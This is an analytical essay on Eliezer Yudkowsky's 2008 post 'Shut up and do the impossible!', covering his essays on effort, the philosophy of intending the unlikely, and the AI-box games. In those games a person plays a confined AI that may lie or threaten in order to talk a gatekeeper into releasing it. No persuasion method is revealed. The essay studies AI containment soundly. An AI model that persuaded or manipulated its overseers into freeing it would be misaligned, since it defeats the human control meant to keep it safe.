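# Yudkowsky's essay "Shut up and do the impossible!" and its use of the AI-box experiment

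## Background: the AI-box games and the earlier essays on effort

"Shut up and do the impossible!" is an essay about how to work on a problem that seems to have no solution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, published it on the blog Overcoming Bias on 8 October 2008, near the end of a series of posts about effort. His main example is a game he had played several times, in which he acted as an AI locked inside a computer and tried to talk another person into releasing it. He wrote for readers of the earlier posts, and much of the essay is hard to follow without them.

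In 2008 Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit he had co-founded, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to its *About* page, Overcoming Bias began in November 2006 as a group blog on how to bring beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. A few dozen people contributed, but Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote most of the posts. Early in 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new sister blog, Less Wrong, and his old posts became its first material. Readers call his linked essays on reasoning and AI, mostly from 2006 to 2009, the Sequences because he arranged them by theme to be read in a set order.

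Much of this writing served a single project, which Yudkowsky called Friendly AI. He meant a very capable AI that reliably does what is good for people. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defined it more exactly as an AI with benevolent motivations that stay stable while it improves itself. Stability matters because they expected such a system to rewrite its own code, perhaps through a million changes in a row, and no change could be allowed to spoil its aims. They compared the AI they wanted to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill, because it would likewise refuse changes that made its motivations worse.

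Containment has little place in this approach. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the Singularity Institute's ideas, states bluntly, "If the AI ever stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

### The AI-box games

People kept suggesting to Yudkowsky that an AI could be contained by sealing it in a computer and letting it communicate only by text with one person. He replied that a mind much smarter than a human would persuade that person to let it out. Some of them answered that no words could make them do it, so he offered to test this.

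In the game Yudkowsky named the AI-box experiment, two people talk in a private text chat, usually for at least two hours. One plays the confined AI and tries to persuade the other, the gatekeeper, to release it. The gatekeeper alone decides and may answer no to everything. If the gatekeeper doesn't release the AI, the AI player pays an agreed sum. Both players keep the conversation secret whatever the result.

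Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean in July 2002, with $20 at stake. Both gatekeepers let him out. His web page on the game lists only these two wins. After people began to offer him stakes in the thousands of dollars, he played three more games, which he reported in *Shut up and do the impossible!*. He won the first, lost the next two, and stopped playing, with a total record of three wins and two losses.

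### Becoming stronger, and trying to try

In the earliest of the essays on effort, *Tsuyoku Naritai! (I Want To Become Stronger)* (2007), Yudkowsky borrowed a Japanese phrase for the resolve to keep improving, which a Go player might say after losing an important match or after winning one. He aimed it at people who confess their biases with some pride but have no plan to reduce them.

Yudkowsky (2008) returned to the subject on 1 October 2008 in *Trying to Try*, which distinguishes setting out to win from setting out to make an effort. Someone who wants to win has to keep looking until a plan is good enough, but someone who only wants to have tried to make a million dollars can buy a lottery ticket.

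### "On Doing the Impossible"

Five days later, *On Doing the Impossible* (Yudkowsky, 2008) addressed problems that people do not even try half-heartedly to solve. Yudkowsky began with what he saw as his own lack of perseverance, which for years he had understood to mean working fourteen hours a day. He could not do that, though it still hurt his pride to admit it, and he had concluded that he lacked the virtue altogether. He changed his mind when he looked back over his work on AI and noticed that he had overestimated the difficulty of almost every important problem in it.

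Yudkowsky wrote that when he first took up AI, he thought in terms of forty years, Manhattan Projects, planet-wide computer networks and millions of programmers. He later considered this a common mistake. People who have no idea how to solve a problem imagine throwing something at it that feels impressive enough to match it. He mentioned a man on an AI mailing list who kept insisting that AI would cost exactly a quadrillion dollars. He thought the big number let people feel they knew how to get AI when they still didn't understand intelligence.

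Yudkowsky kept working on the problem because of the number of lives at stake. About 150,000 people die every day. If a self-improving AI could stop that, building it one hour sooner would save some 6,000 lives, and he thought that was enough to justify a career. In 1998 he wrote a long proposal for such an AI. Brian Atkins, an entrepreneur who had just sold a web company, emailed to ask whether a team of reasonable size could build it. Yudkowsky told him no, it would take a Manhattan Project and thirty years. A year or two later he heard about open-source software and decided that a small organisation could at least do some groundwork, such as developing new programming languages. That idea led to the Singularity Institute, with Atkins as its founding funder.

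By 2008 Yudkowsky regarded the open-source strategy as "entirely wrong", but he was interested in how his estimate had changed. After a year of thinking, he had gone from "nothing I can do" to seeing a possible path, and the problem looked a little less impossible.

Yudkowsky at first left Friendly AI out of his plans completely, because he thought it both impossible and pointless to deceive a superintelligence about the right thing to do. He had also written off a precise understanding of intelligence. Later he came to see both as extremely difficult instead, which meant he had to work on them. In retrospect he found his earlier logic deranged, since the requirements don't shrink to suit what a researcher can manage. Individual problems became less frightening, but the total amount of work grew as items moved from the "impossible" list to the "to do" list.

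He then noticed other AI researchers calling things impossible that looked fairly straightforward to him. He concluded that people use the word to mean either that there is a mathematical proof, from stated axioms, that something cannot be done, or that "I can't see any way to do that." He admitted that he had always used it in the second, weaker sense.

The weak sense of "impossible" describes the speaker more than the problem. According to Yudkowsky, it arises when a person searches memory for a way to attack a problem in a field they don't understand. They find nothing, and the lack of an approach feels like a property of the problem. But finding nothing doesn't show how much work will remain once the confusion clears. After a year or two of study, the same problem may look far easier, provided that the person avoids blind alleys and has enough native ability.

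This gives a rough way to tell which seemingly impossible problems are worth reconsidering. People understand gears well enough to prove that no arrangement of them will run forever, and they know enough about how stars burn to see that building one from scratch would be hard. More study won't change those conclusions, because they rest on knowledge. Yudkowsky expected apparent difficulty to drop most for confusing problems, which are also the ones that intimidate people most.

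But few people get as far as the year of study. Yudkowsky described a vicious cycle in which nobody tries what seems impossible, so it goes on seeming impossible. He thought he had escaped it partly by luck. He was driven enough to take "forty years and a Manhattan Project" as a reason to start early, and ignorant enough not to see the whole task. If he had known from the start that he needed a provably correct Friendly AI, he wrote, he would probably have "burst into flames". In his view, most researchers who aimed at general AI were protected instead by the belief that they had found the key and would be done in five years.

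The example rests on one man's memory of how hard things looked to him, and in 2008 he had solved neither AI nor Friendly AI. A lower estimate might mean progress, or it might mean that he had lost sight of the obstacles. In an older document, *What is Friendly AI?*, the Singularity Institute judged that Friendly AI would take little effort compared with creating AI in the first place, and it thought true AI possible within ten years. Seven years of work on Friendly AI had made it look much harder. This fits what Yudkowsky said about the growing mountain better than it fits the suggestion that familiarity makes a problem shrink.

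Readers of the post argued both sides. Phil Goetz pointed out that philosophers had worked on "impossible" problems for thousands of years, and that science began when some of them turned to problems they had a chance of solving, which eventually led to solutions for most of the impossible ones too. His objection is serious because he accepts that the problems were soluble but argues that attacking them directly was a poor way to solve them. Years later another commenter, bfinn, asked for a list of problems that nearly all experts had once thought insoluble, and suggested public-key encryption, in which anyone can know how a message is encoded without being able to decode it. Such a list would be better evidence than an autobiography, though it would also need to include the problems that people spent whole careers on without result.

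Yudkowsky acknowledged that such careers exist. He compared attempting the impossible to a poker game in which exceptional talent is only the ante and the chips are years of one's life. In his view, anyone who could not bear to lose those years should do something else. He thought most people should always stick to the possible and everyone should do so most of the time, and he refused to say that everybody should attempt something impossible once for the lesson in it. He called "never give up" ridiculous and considered knowing when to lose hope an important skill. He made an exception for people who want something more than thirty years of their life, or who fear something worse than having wasted those years.

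He also thought the reluctance to take such a gamble visibly affected research. The mathematician Richard Hamming used to ask fellow scientists what the important problems in their field were, and then why they were not working on them. Yudkowsky answered that the important problems look frightening and do not promise ten publications a year, or any progress at all.

At the end he returned to perseverance, which he now divided into three timescales. Over seconds, it means not giving up at the first sign of difficulty; over hours, doing the work; and over years, staying with a very hard problem even though it is inconvenient and other work would pay better. He said he had to learn the first, still struggled with the second, and found the third natural. Most advice about perseverance concerns the hours, but the vicious cycle does its harm within seconds, when a person glances at a problem,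 sees no way to approach it, and says "impossible".

### "Make an Extraordinary Effort"

The next day, 7 October, Yudkowsky asked what kind of effort someone who stays with the problem should make. He opened *Make an Extraordinary Effort* with a claim from a book on swordsmanship that a merely "strong" effort usually brings mediocre results. He agreed, and added that the slightest effort is enough to convince people that they have done their best.

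Yudkowsky placed isshokenmei above the wish to become stronger. This Japanese expression once described the loyalty a samurai owed in return for his position. He translated its modern sense as "make a desperate effort", meaning to try as hard as possible, as if one's life were at stake. He thought people needed this kind of effort even to reason well. His example was Robert Aumann, a Nobel laureate and believing Orthodox Jew who proved a theorem about how rational people with the same starting assumptions must come to agree. Yudkowsky, an atheist, thought Aumann's faith showed that a person can master the mathematics of probability and still fail to apply it everywhere.

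But he did not think desperation was enough. Almost anyone can summon the will to lift more weight than usual for thirty seconds. If the weight is a truck, straining will not work, and the person has to find another way to get it off the ground. That may be something that nobody taught at school and that other people do not expect and might not understand. Yudkowsky called it an extraordinary effort when someone leaves routine and convention to search for a method that might work. He ranked this above a desperate effort, which puts more force into methods the person already knows.

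He tried to support the ranking by comparing countries. Japan had more studious students and a word for desperate effort, yet it did not lead the United States in science, which he attributed to Americans' greater willingness to take risks and depart from the crowd. This explanation relies heavily on national character. One commenter replied that Japan was well ahead for its population if patents were a fair measure of innovation, and others answered that they were not. The truck example is better support because it doesn't depend on any claim about Japan.

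An extraordinary effort is also more dangerous, because it means stepping outside conventions that often protect other people. A person who strains too hard at a weight may tear a muscle and be permanently injured, but the harm stops there. A person with a clever new idea for moving the truck may blow it up, along with any number of bystanders. Yudkowsky also compared a business owner who works desperately for profit to avoid bankruptcy with one who goes to extraordinary lengths for profit to hide an embezzlement.

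Yudkowsky therefore did not recommend breaking rules for its own sake. A friend of his younger brother once wanted to change the rules of a well-designed game just because he found ordinary rules boring. Yudkowsky told him to break rules only when he had an overwhelmingly good reason, and said that even this would bring him enough trouble for one lifetime.

Yudkowsky thought the survival of humanity was a good enough reason. Many people had told him that work on Friendly AI was futile because profit-seeking corporations would build the first AIs, or because the military would build them as weapons. He disagreed with their assumptions but didn't argue the point. He was amazed that they recognised a terrible outcome as the default and shrugged. If he had believed what they did, he would have started looking for a way to avoid the default. Others advised him to earn a doctorate and publish ordinary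 papers so that scientists and investors would listen. He estimated that this would take ten years or more and asked whether humanity could survive if everyone did everything the normal way.

This reply answers only one version of the charge. Someone who says "corporations will build it first, so there is nothing to be done" has used "impossible" in the weak sense, and Yudkowsky was right to ask whether that person had looked for a way around the obstacle. But the forecast about corporations might still be correct, and a small group might still be unable to change the outcome. Yudkowsky did have a rough plan. He did not count on even a tenth of the population to think outside its habits, so he pictured a small, privately funded project, a "brain in a box in a basement", that would need only a few unusual people and donors. He granted that keeping things ordinary is often a sound rule and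 that the risks of departing from it add up, but he complained that people noticed those risks and overlooked the downsides of staying ordinary.

The danger Yudkowsky had described also bears on his own project. One reader remarked that bold, unconventional effort conflicted with the aim of getting Friendly AI perfectly right on the first attempt, and asked whether anyone becomes a master of the blade without beginning to cut. Another suggested that if a single slip meant losing a leg, it would make sense to practise with a foam sword until skilled. Yudkowsky's example of the exploding truck had already given grounds for this worry, but he gave no method for telling in advance which extraordinary measures would endanger bystanders.

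A different reader objected to Yudkowsky's use of the Japanese phrase isshokenmei. In that reader's experience, teachers drill it into Japanese children from nursery school on, and it long ago lost any deep meaning. A parent who says it before an exam means little more than "Try your best." If so, the phrase was an awkward choice, because Yudkowsky had ended *Trying to Try* less than a week earlier by telling his readers not to try their best. The objection doesn't affect his distinction between straining harder and trying differently, since he defined both in English, but it weakens his picture of Japan as a culture of life-or-death effort.

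"Shut up and do the impossible!" followed one day later, on 8 October. It was included in *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, the 2015 book-length collection of the Sequences. The last of the collection's six books, *Becoming Stronger*, is about individual and collective self-improvement. In its first part, Yudkowsky describes his biggest philosophical mistakes. The second part, "Challenging the Difficult", contains eight essays. It opens with two from the tsuyoku naritai group, followed by "Trying to Try", "Use the Try Harder, Luke", "On Doing the Impossible" and "Make an Extraordinary Effort". "Shut Up and Do the Impossible!" is seventh, and "Final Words" is last.

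## What the essay argues and how it uses the games

Yudkowsky began *Shut up and do the impossible!* by ranking the kinds of effort from his earlier posts, from steady improvement through desperate effort to extraordinary effort. He then asked what to do if even an extraordinary effort will not be enough because the problem is impossible. When he was younger, he complained that nobody could prove an AI correct or understand morality or subjective experience. The essay's title is the message he wished he could send back to himself at that age.

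Yudkowsky chose the AI-box game as his example because many people thought it was impossible even after they heard that he had won. On the Something Awful forums, one baffled reader said that a gatekeeper could type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages, and another wondered whether the tests were faked. Yudkowsky called the game the least impossible of the impossible things he had done, and much easier than explaining consciousness in terms of simpler parts. He asked readers who saw it as merely an interesting challenge to imagine finding it as ridiculous as the people on the forums did.

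### Why more effort is not enough

Someone who has to play the AI and resists the urge to give up at once could play, lose, and try to do better next time. Yudkowsky thought this steady improvement might work eventually, but it could take a long time, and sometimes a single failure is unacceptable. He did see some value in planning a second attempt, because a person who asks exactly how they could do better, by skill and not by luck, is no longer in awe of the problem.

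A desperate effort fails for a different reason. The game looks impossible because the player has searched for ways to win and found none, so they have no promising approach to put more effort into.

A player can make an extraordinary effort, which means looking for new paths, and still not get out of the box. Yudkowsky imagines a player who leaves their comfort zone, brainstorms for five minutes, and comes back with wild ideas, none of them good enough, because the gatekeeper can still say no. This player has done everything the advice required and would be right to claim an extraordinary effort.

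So Yudkowsky changed the goal. The player has to get out, and trying does not count. An imaginary opponent objected that "succeed" is not a primitive action, because a player can choose what to type but not whether the gatekeeper gives in. The opponent added that some challenges cannot be won. Yudkowsky replied, "True. Now shut up and do the impossible."

This is hardly an argument, but the demand can still make a practical difference. As in *Trying to Try*, it changes when the search ends, so the player can't stop after five minutes with a list of bad ideas. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about AI researchers who told him Friendly AI was impossible. He doubted they had tried even for the sake of trying. If they agreed to think about it for five minutes, he expected them to find nothing, because they would only want to defend themselves by saying they had tried.

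If a search can end only in success, there is no right time to give up. Yudkowsky didn't explain in this essay when to give up, although two days earlier he had called knowing when to lose hope an important skill.

### The awful tension

Anyone who accepts the demand has to see all the reasons why the problem cannot be solved while still intending to solve it. Yudkowsky called the result an "awful tension" and thought that people would try to escape it, most simply by saying "impossible" and giving up.

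Another way is to seize on a poor solution. People sometimes told Yudkowsky how he must have won, but they suggested methods to which a gatekeeper would obviously keep saying no. He thought they were trying too hard to convince themselves that the problem wasn't impossible.

Yudkowsky also counted faith in success as an escape. He argued that people gain nothing by talking themselves into a high probability of winning, and that they may work less hard because they trust the universe to be fair. He told readers not to use doublethink to raise their true estimate of their chances by even "one iota".

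Settling for having tried is harder to recognise as an escape. A person may honestly admit that the outcome is uncertain and take comfort from that, since they will have tried whatever happens. Yudkowsky wrote that "the certainty of uncertainty can be a relief", and he wanted people to refuse that relief too.

Yudkowsky thought it necessary to keep the reasons for failure in view to guard against false solutions. A player who forgets that the gatekeeper can always say no will soon settle on a plan that a simple "no" defeats. In the same passage he added in parentheses, without an example, that someone who can state exactly why a thing is impossible is often close to a solution. This rule is plausible for problems that are impossible in the weak sense, because an exact statement of the obstacle provides a test for each new idea. But it can't hold for every problem. Physicists can state exactly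 why no arrangement of gears will run forever, and this brings them no closer to building one that does. Sometimes the exact statement leads to a proof that the thing cannot be done. Such a proof is also worth having, but people who have promised themselves to accept only success may be slow to recognise it.

### Friendly AI without a probability

Yudkowsky suggested that a person in this position might even be justified in refusing to use probabilities. When people asked him how likely humanity was to survive, or how likely he was to build a Friendly AI, he said he didn't know how to answer. He ruled out zero because he could see that the problem was not truly impossible. He had solved some seemingly impossible problems before, but this one was harder than any of them, and he planned to work on it for longer. He didn't know how to turn all this into a number. His only intuition was that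 the chance depended heavily on his own choices and on unknown unknowns, which made any estimate "wildly unstable".

He then declared that building a Friendly AI is impossible, and hoped that by now his readers would not panic. He used this to explain his attitude to people's bright suggestions, such as building a community of AIs that would be Friendly as a whole although no single member was trustworthy, keeping an AI in a box, or "just" making an AI that does some particular thing. Yudkowsky wrote that explaining the specific flaws in each would be a long story, but that his general rule was to be very suspicious of any solution that seemed to involve only an ordinary effort.

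The rule is weaker than it looks, because if Yudkowsky meant "impossible" only in the weak sense, his failure to find a way is little evidence against someone else's claim to have found one. He must also claim that he understood the problem well enough to see obstacles that newcomers missed. He did claim this, saying that it takes a mature understanding to appreciate the impossibility. But then a proposal should fail because it runs into one of those obstacles, regardless of how much effort went into it.

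The rule makes more sense as a way of deciding how much attention to give a proposal before examining it. An idea that took an afternoon is unlikely to solve a problem that has resisted years of work. Yudkowsky supposed that an easy shortcut would be fine to take if it existed, but he had not yet found one in any impossible problem he had taken on.

### "The hard way"

Yudkowsky had revealed only one thing about how he won. Someone noticed that he was reading Hacker News, a discussion site, and posted a topic called "Ask Eliezer Yudkowsky", which readers voted onto the front page. He felt obliged to say something, though he thought all his reasons for secrecy still held. He answered that there was no super-clever special trick and that he "just did it the hard way". In the essay he added that he had not bribed the other player or otherwise violated the spirit of the experiment. The hint supports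 his warning against expecting an easy way out, but he did not explain what the hard way involved.

Soon after the hint, Yudkowsky admitted that the game had never seemed impossible to him. He explained that people may be convinced by an argument even if they can't think of one that would convince them.

The admission limits what the games can illustrate. They are a good example of observers wrongly calling something impossible because they couldn't find a way to do it themselves. But the advice is for people to whom the problem looks impossible, and it didn't look impossible to Yudkowsky when he won. He had reasonably told readers early on that he obviously wouldn't pick an example that was really impossible, but he needed one where he saw no solution at first and later found one. He mentioned having solved other impossible problems, but he didn't name them.

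The games Yudkowsky lost may come closer. The money had tempted him into playing, and when he began to lose, he made a desperate effort, the only one he described in the games, and lost anyway. Both the losing and the desperation hurt, and he wrote that it "wrecked" him for that day and the next. He stopped playing because he didn't like the person he turned into.

A reader's comment on *Shut up and do the impossible!* quotes Benjamin Franklin's warning that if two equally good players play for a considerable sum, the one who loves money most will lose, because anxiety about the result leads to mistakes. Yudkowsky's two losses are too few to confirm this, and the later gatekeepers may simply have been harder to persuade. But the losses don't support the idea that a greater need to win makes winning more likely.

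Yudkowsky told readers to reserve this kind of effort for very special occasions and warned them that they could lose and that it would hurt. He saw nothing heroic in making an effort harder than it has to be. But he also thought that "adult problems" only begin to appear at this level of effort.

### Intending what one does not expect to achieve

Yudkowsky wanted people to really intend to solve the problem without expecting to solve it. This demand assumes that such an intention is possible, but philosophers disagree about whether anyone can intend something without believing that they will do it. Yudkowsky also thought that people who believe they will fail won't hold themselves to a high enough standard.

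The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that a person can intend to do something without being confident of success. In *Intending* (1978), he described a man who writes heavily on a page because he intends to produce ten legible carbon copies. The man does not know, or believe with any confidence, that he is succeeding, but if all ten copies are coming out, he is certainly making them intentionally. Davidson also described a man who writes a will intending to provide for his children, though he may doubt until his death that it will work.

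One reply is that these men intend only to try. Davidson thought this sounded wrong, because we would sooner say that the man with the carbon paper is trying to make the copies and intends to make them. The reply has defenders, though, and Speaks asked in his lecture notes, *Davidson on pure intending* (2009), whether such cases involve the intention that Davidson needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reports another difficulty. If a man intends only to try, he has done what he intended even when he tries and fails, and that seems false. Yudkowsky made much the same complaint about the player who brainstorms for five minutes and goes home.

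The British philosopher Paul Grice held the opposite view, that in the strict sense a person intends to do something only if they are sure they will do it. He imagined a man who says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday and then adds that he may be in prison by Tuesday evening. Grice thought the man should have said that he intended to go if he was not in prison. Davidson answered that the man's original statement was misleading but accurate, and that such conditions would never end because nobody can list everything that might stop them.

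Davidson held that people cannot intend what they believe to be impossible. He allowed that being reasonably sure of failure may also rule out an intention, but simple uncertainty need not weaken one. His account therefore allows for the state Yudkowsky described, in which a person expects neither to lose nor to win. But Yudkowsky depends on the weak sense of "impossible". On Davidson's account, he could not have intended to build a Friendly AI if he had believed that nobody could ever build one.

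But the man with the carbon paper knows to press hard, while someone facing a problem that is impossible in the weak sense doesn't know what to do. Davidson distinguished intentions from mere wishes by speaking of things "that I think I see my way clear to doing". He didn't quite make this a requirement, but it suggests that a person who sees no way at all may only be wishing. A possible answer is that Yudkowsky told the player to resolve to "figure out how to get out of the Box", and a person can start figuring something out at once, for example by writing down exactly why each known method fails.

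A more recent paper, Marušić's *Belief and Difficult Action* (2012), challenges him more strongly. It argues that a decision is serious only if the person believes they will carry it out. Marušić's example is a smoker who decides to quit after reading that most ex-smokers try several times, often as many as eight to ten, before they quit for good. If the smoker tells friends, "I've decided to quit smoking, but it is likely that I'll fail," the decision doesn't sound serious. It would also be hard to explain why the smoker would move their dinner reservations to the non-smoking section. Marušić concludes that people should sometimes believe they will succeed even though the evidence is against it.

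Marušić shares Yudkowsky's dislike of mere trying. In the 3:16 AM interview *evidence agency and bad faith*, he remarked that a promise to try to be faithful to a loved one rings hollow. But Marušić recommends a belief that Yudkowsky would have called a form of faith, and Yudkowsky had told his readers not to raise their estimates that way.

The two may not be in direct conflict, because Marušić's argument covers only actions that are "up to us", which Rioux explains in *Hope* as actions at which we fail only if we stop trying. Quitting smoking may be such an action, but winning the AI-box game isn't, since a player can keep trying until time runs out and still lose. Nor is building a Friendly AI, since a researcher who never gives up may still fail. Even if Marušić is right about the smoker, his argument could at most require the player or the researcher to believe that they will keep trying.

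Rioux thinks even the smoker can do without the belief. She describes Betsy, who has a poor record with exercise and decides to run a marathon. Betsy isn't confident she will manage it, but she doesn't believe she will fail either. She hopes to run it, and because she focuses on success as a real possibility, she looks for ways to avoid her earlier mistakes. She tries different training plans, runs with a partner, and hires an expensive coach. It would be strange to call her decision insincere. Betsy is a better model for Yudkowsky's solver than the man with the carbon paper, because she has to search for the means as she goes. The main difference is that Rioux wants people to focus on the possibility of success so that thoughts of past failure don't discourage them, while Yudkowsky wanted them to stay fully aware of the reasons to expect failure.

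Philosophers still dispute whether an intention is itself a belief that one will act. Hauthaler (2023), in *Strong cognitivist weaknesses*, argues against Marušić and John Schwenkler's defence of the claim that it is. Some philosophers take a middle position, that forming an intention only makes people more confident that they will act. Yudkowsky could accept this view. He believed his chance of success depended on his choices, so a firm decision to keep working would be a real reason to raise his estimate of that chance somewhat, without doublethink.

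### Choosing between projects

The refusal to give a probability is harder to defend. Rioux notes that even philosophers who want someone to believe they will succeed let that person consult their track record when deciding whether to commit. These philosophers object to using it afterwards to predict whether the person will follow through. Yudkowsky's refusal fits the later stage well enough, since a player in the middle of a game has little to gain from working out the odds. But some of the people who asked him about Friendly AI may still have been deciding whether to work on it or fund it.

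One reader answered the essay with a story about three men on a sinking boat. The first wants to patch the leaks, the second wants to reach land before the drinking water runs out, and the third wants to design a better ship. The reader thought all three had a point, but that how much work each plan deserves depends on how possible it is. Another reader predicted that Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's co-blogger, would not accept "I don't know" as an answer.

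Another reader had thought of offering Yudkowsky odds of 20 to 1 on the game itself, or $2,000 against his $100. The bet would favour the reader only if Yudkowsky's chance of winning was below 1 in 21, a little under 5%. Yudkowsky had won three of five games. That is a small sample, and the gatekeepers differed, but it gives people some basis for arguing about the odds. Before he played for thousands of dollars, he also checked that his challengers could afford to lose, which implies that he thought he had a real chance of winning.

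An unstable estimate can still be good enough to make a choice. Suppose a risky project would do a thousand times as much good as a safe one that is certain to work. On average, the risky project does more good if its chance of success is above 1 in 1,000. Someone whose estimate swings between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 can therefore choose it without settling on a figure. If their estimate swings between 1 in 10 and 1 in a million, they cannot tell which project is better, and a potential colleague or donor would want to know that. Yudkowsky could reasonably have declined to name a single number and still given a range, or the lowest chance of success at which he would think the work worth doing.

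Some estimate of the chance of success is also useful after the work has begun. Paul and Morton (2016), in *Grit*, ask whether it is at all irrational for someone to give up a goal they have no obligation to pursue once they believe they will probably fail. A person who has refused to estimate their chances may never notice that they have reached that point.

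## The secret transcripts and what the games can show

The players in Yudkowsky's five games have kept their conversations secret, so outsiders know little more than who won each game. Readers have had to decide whether to believe the reported results and, if so, what they prove.

### The five games and their rules

The first two games are better documented than the others. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a message sent to the SL4 mailing list on 6 July, lists Yudkowsky's games with Nathan Russell and David McFadzean and links to earlier messages about each. The game with McFadzean took about four hours. A gatekeeper had to listen for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky could continue after that for as long as the gatekeeper was willing.

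Yudkowsky described the other three games in a single paragraph of *Shut up and do the impossible!*, without names, dates or the exact sum staked in each. People offered to pay him if he could persuade them to release him, in one case $5,000. These later gatekeepers risked thousands of dollars of their own, whereas Russell and McFadzean had each given up a small prize by releasing him.

Before the first two games, the players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote the full rules after the second game, though he said he had followed the AI player's part of them in both games. Under these rules, the AI player may promise or threaten anything within the story but may not offer the gatekeeper real money or send real thugs. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets the AI out, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" does not count.

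The gatekeeper must keep talking until the minimum time is up, but may resist by using logic or illogic, flatly refusing, or dropping out of character. The gatekeeper has the final say in any dispute about the rules. The usual ethical limits on persuasion don't apply to the AI player, so he may lie. Afterwards the players may reveal only the outcome, unless both agree to reveal more.

Yudkowsky wanted the game to settle a disputed question and didn't intend it to be fair. If one side turned out to have no chance, that would be an answer. For the same reason, he said in 2002 that he would play only against people who seriously proposed to contain a superhuman AI in a box and could not imagine how it would persuade them. He relaxed this policy for the three later games. His new opponents seemed merely curious to him, so his third win is less relevant to the original dispute than the first two.

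### Why he kept the transcripts secret

Yudkowsky gave two reasons in the rules for keeping the transcripts secret. Neither player would need to worry about public embarrassment, whether over the AI player's trickery or the gatekeeper's stubbornness. If the gatekeeper released the AI, onlookers also could not say that they would never have fallen for what the AI player said.

On 9 July 2002, a member of the mailing list asked whether the conversations were still secret. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, answered that secrecy was part of the point, because people who didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper would find it harder to convince themselves that it couldn't happen to them. He added, "I don't want anyone else to know the human root password." A root password gives complete control of a computer. He was probably half joking, and his two later losses suggest that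 he had no such password.

In the comments on *Shut up and do the impossible!* in October 2008, Yudkowsky gave ethical reasons for having stopped playing, but not for keeping the transcripts secret. He had started partly because he thought he had an ability he could never try out in real life, and he wanted to know whether his ethics were really holding him back or he was just overestimating himself. The games let him test this, but they also meant practising abilities he didn't think he should practise. He also thought the gatekeepers probably hadn't understood what they were agreeing to, so "there wasn't really informed consent".

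This last concern is also a good reason not to publish the transcripts. A gatekeeper who didn't know what was coming has a strong claim to keep the conversation private, and the rules already required Yudkowsky to get that person's agreement before releasing it.

Yudkowsky's wish to keep onlookers from saying "I wouldn't have been convinced by that" is harder to judge. An argument chosen for one person may look feeble to everyone else, so a published transcript could easily have left readers more confident than they should be. But he was asking people to change their minds because of an event while withholding the evidence they needed to examine it, and they could still say that nothing had happened.

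### Doubts about the games

The first objections came within two days of the announcement. On 7 July 2002, Michael Wiik called the idea ridiculous and asked what would happen if the person playing the AI lied, starting with the promise to follow the rules. Yudkowsky replied that the AI player could not cheat without the gatekeeper's consent, because the gatekeeper had to announce the release. He thought that if an AI player could get that consent, that would itself show something.

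This deals with an AI player who cheats the gatekeeper. It does not help if the two of them deceive everyone else.

Hal Finney was more impressed. He wrote that he would never have believed two hours of conversation could change the mind of someone who seemed so committed. But he wondered how committed the gatekeepers had really been, and what they imagined would happen if they let the AI out. He suggested holding a public conversation with each gatekeeper before the game, so that other people could question them and give them reasons to keep the AI in. On 8 July Yudkowsky called this a very interesting point and promised to suggest it next time. He added the proposal to his page of rules, but his account of the three later games doesn't mention such a conversation.

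Finney's doubt matters more than Wiik's, because the games were supposed to test people who had firmly made up their minds. A gatekeeper who released the AI with only $10 at stake may not have cared much. A public record of the gatekeepers' commitment would have resolved this doubt without revealing anything said in the games.

After the 2008 essay, the commenter Ron Garret went further and refused to believe the results. He pointed out that the only evidence of a win was the gatekeeper's statement, and that Yudkowsky could have arranged for the gatekeeper to make it. Pseudoscience has a long history of hoaxes, and Garret thought a hoax was by far the more likely explanation. He also considered it unethical by scientific standards to build so much mystery around an anecdote.

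Another commenter said that if the gatekeepers were invented, Yudkowsky would have had to create them years in advance and make them believable to other people on the list. Five minutes of searching turned up traces of Nathan Russell elsewhere. This makes invented gatekeepers unlikely, but it doesn't rule out real ones who agreed to lie.

The losses are better evidence against a hoax. If Yudkowsky had been faking results to make AI look dangerous, he would have had little reason to report two defeats, especially since hardly anyone knew he had played those games. He could still have reported them to make the wins more believable, but that would have taken a fair amount of patience.

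One of the gatekeepers, Russell Wallace, also joined the discussion. He said he had not let the AI out, so he must have played in one of the two games that Yudkowsky lost. He could not discuss specifics, but he said that Yudkowsky had used no cheap tricks and that both of them had followed the spirit of the rules as well as the letter. He also said that he had seriously considered the question of releasing the AI throughout the game but was never on the verge of doing it. When Garret asked how anyone could know that Wallace was not another of Yudkowsky's inventions, Wallace replied that he hadn't let the AI out.

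A commenter called Silas complained instead that without a transcript nobody could tell what the rules really were. Taken literally, they require a gatekeeper to give up money knowingly and admit to having been persuaded. Silas could not see what would count as a fair way to achieve that, so he learned little from Wallace's assurance that there had been no cheap tricks. Other readers disagreed about whether methods they had thought of would break the rule against real-world considerations.

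The rules make the gatekeeper the judge of such disputes, but the gatekeeper's ruling settles only who won. Silas's complaint still matters, because if a gatekeeper gave in for a reason that existed only because it was a game, the result would have no bearing on a real AI. Yudkowsky says he kept to the spirit of the experiment, which counts against this possibility, but readers cannot check his claim.

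Much later, a commenter who thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot was already trying to manipulate its users argued that secrecy was wrong in any case. If Yudkowsky had found a human weakness that an AI might exploit, people needed to know about it so they could guard against it. If there were countless such weaknesses, he could reveal one and use another next time. If he couldn't easily find another, the one he had might be especially dangerous.

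In an earlier exchange on the same page, one reader argued that describing such a method to AI researchers would protect them from it. Another worried that the researchers would then feel safe from methods nobody had described yet. A third answered that people who learn of one weakness they had missed should expect to find others.

The case for publishing the transcripts is strong if many people share a single weakness. Yudkowsky's losses and his statement that he used no special trick make this less likely. If he won by responding to a particular person over several hours, other people might learn very little about their own weak points from the transcript, and publishing it would still expose that person.

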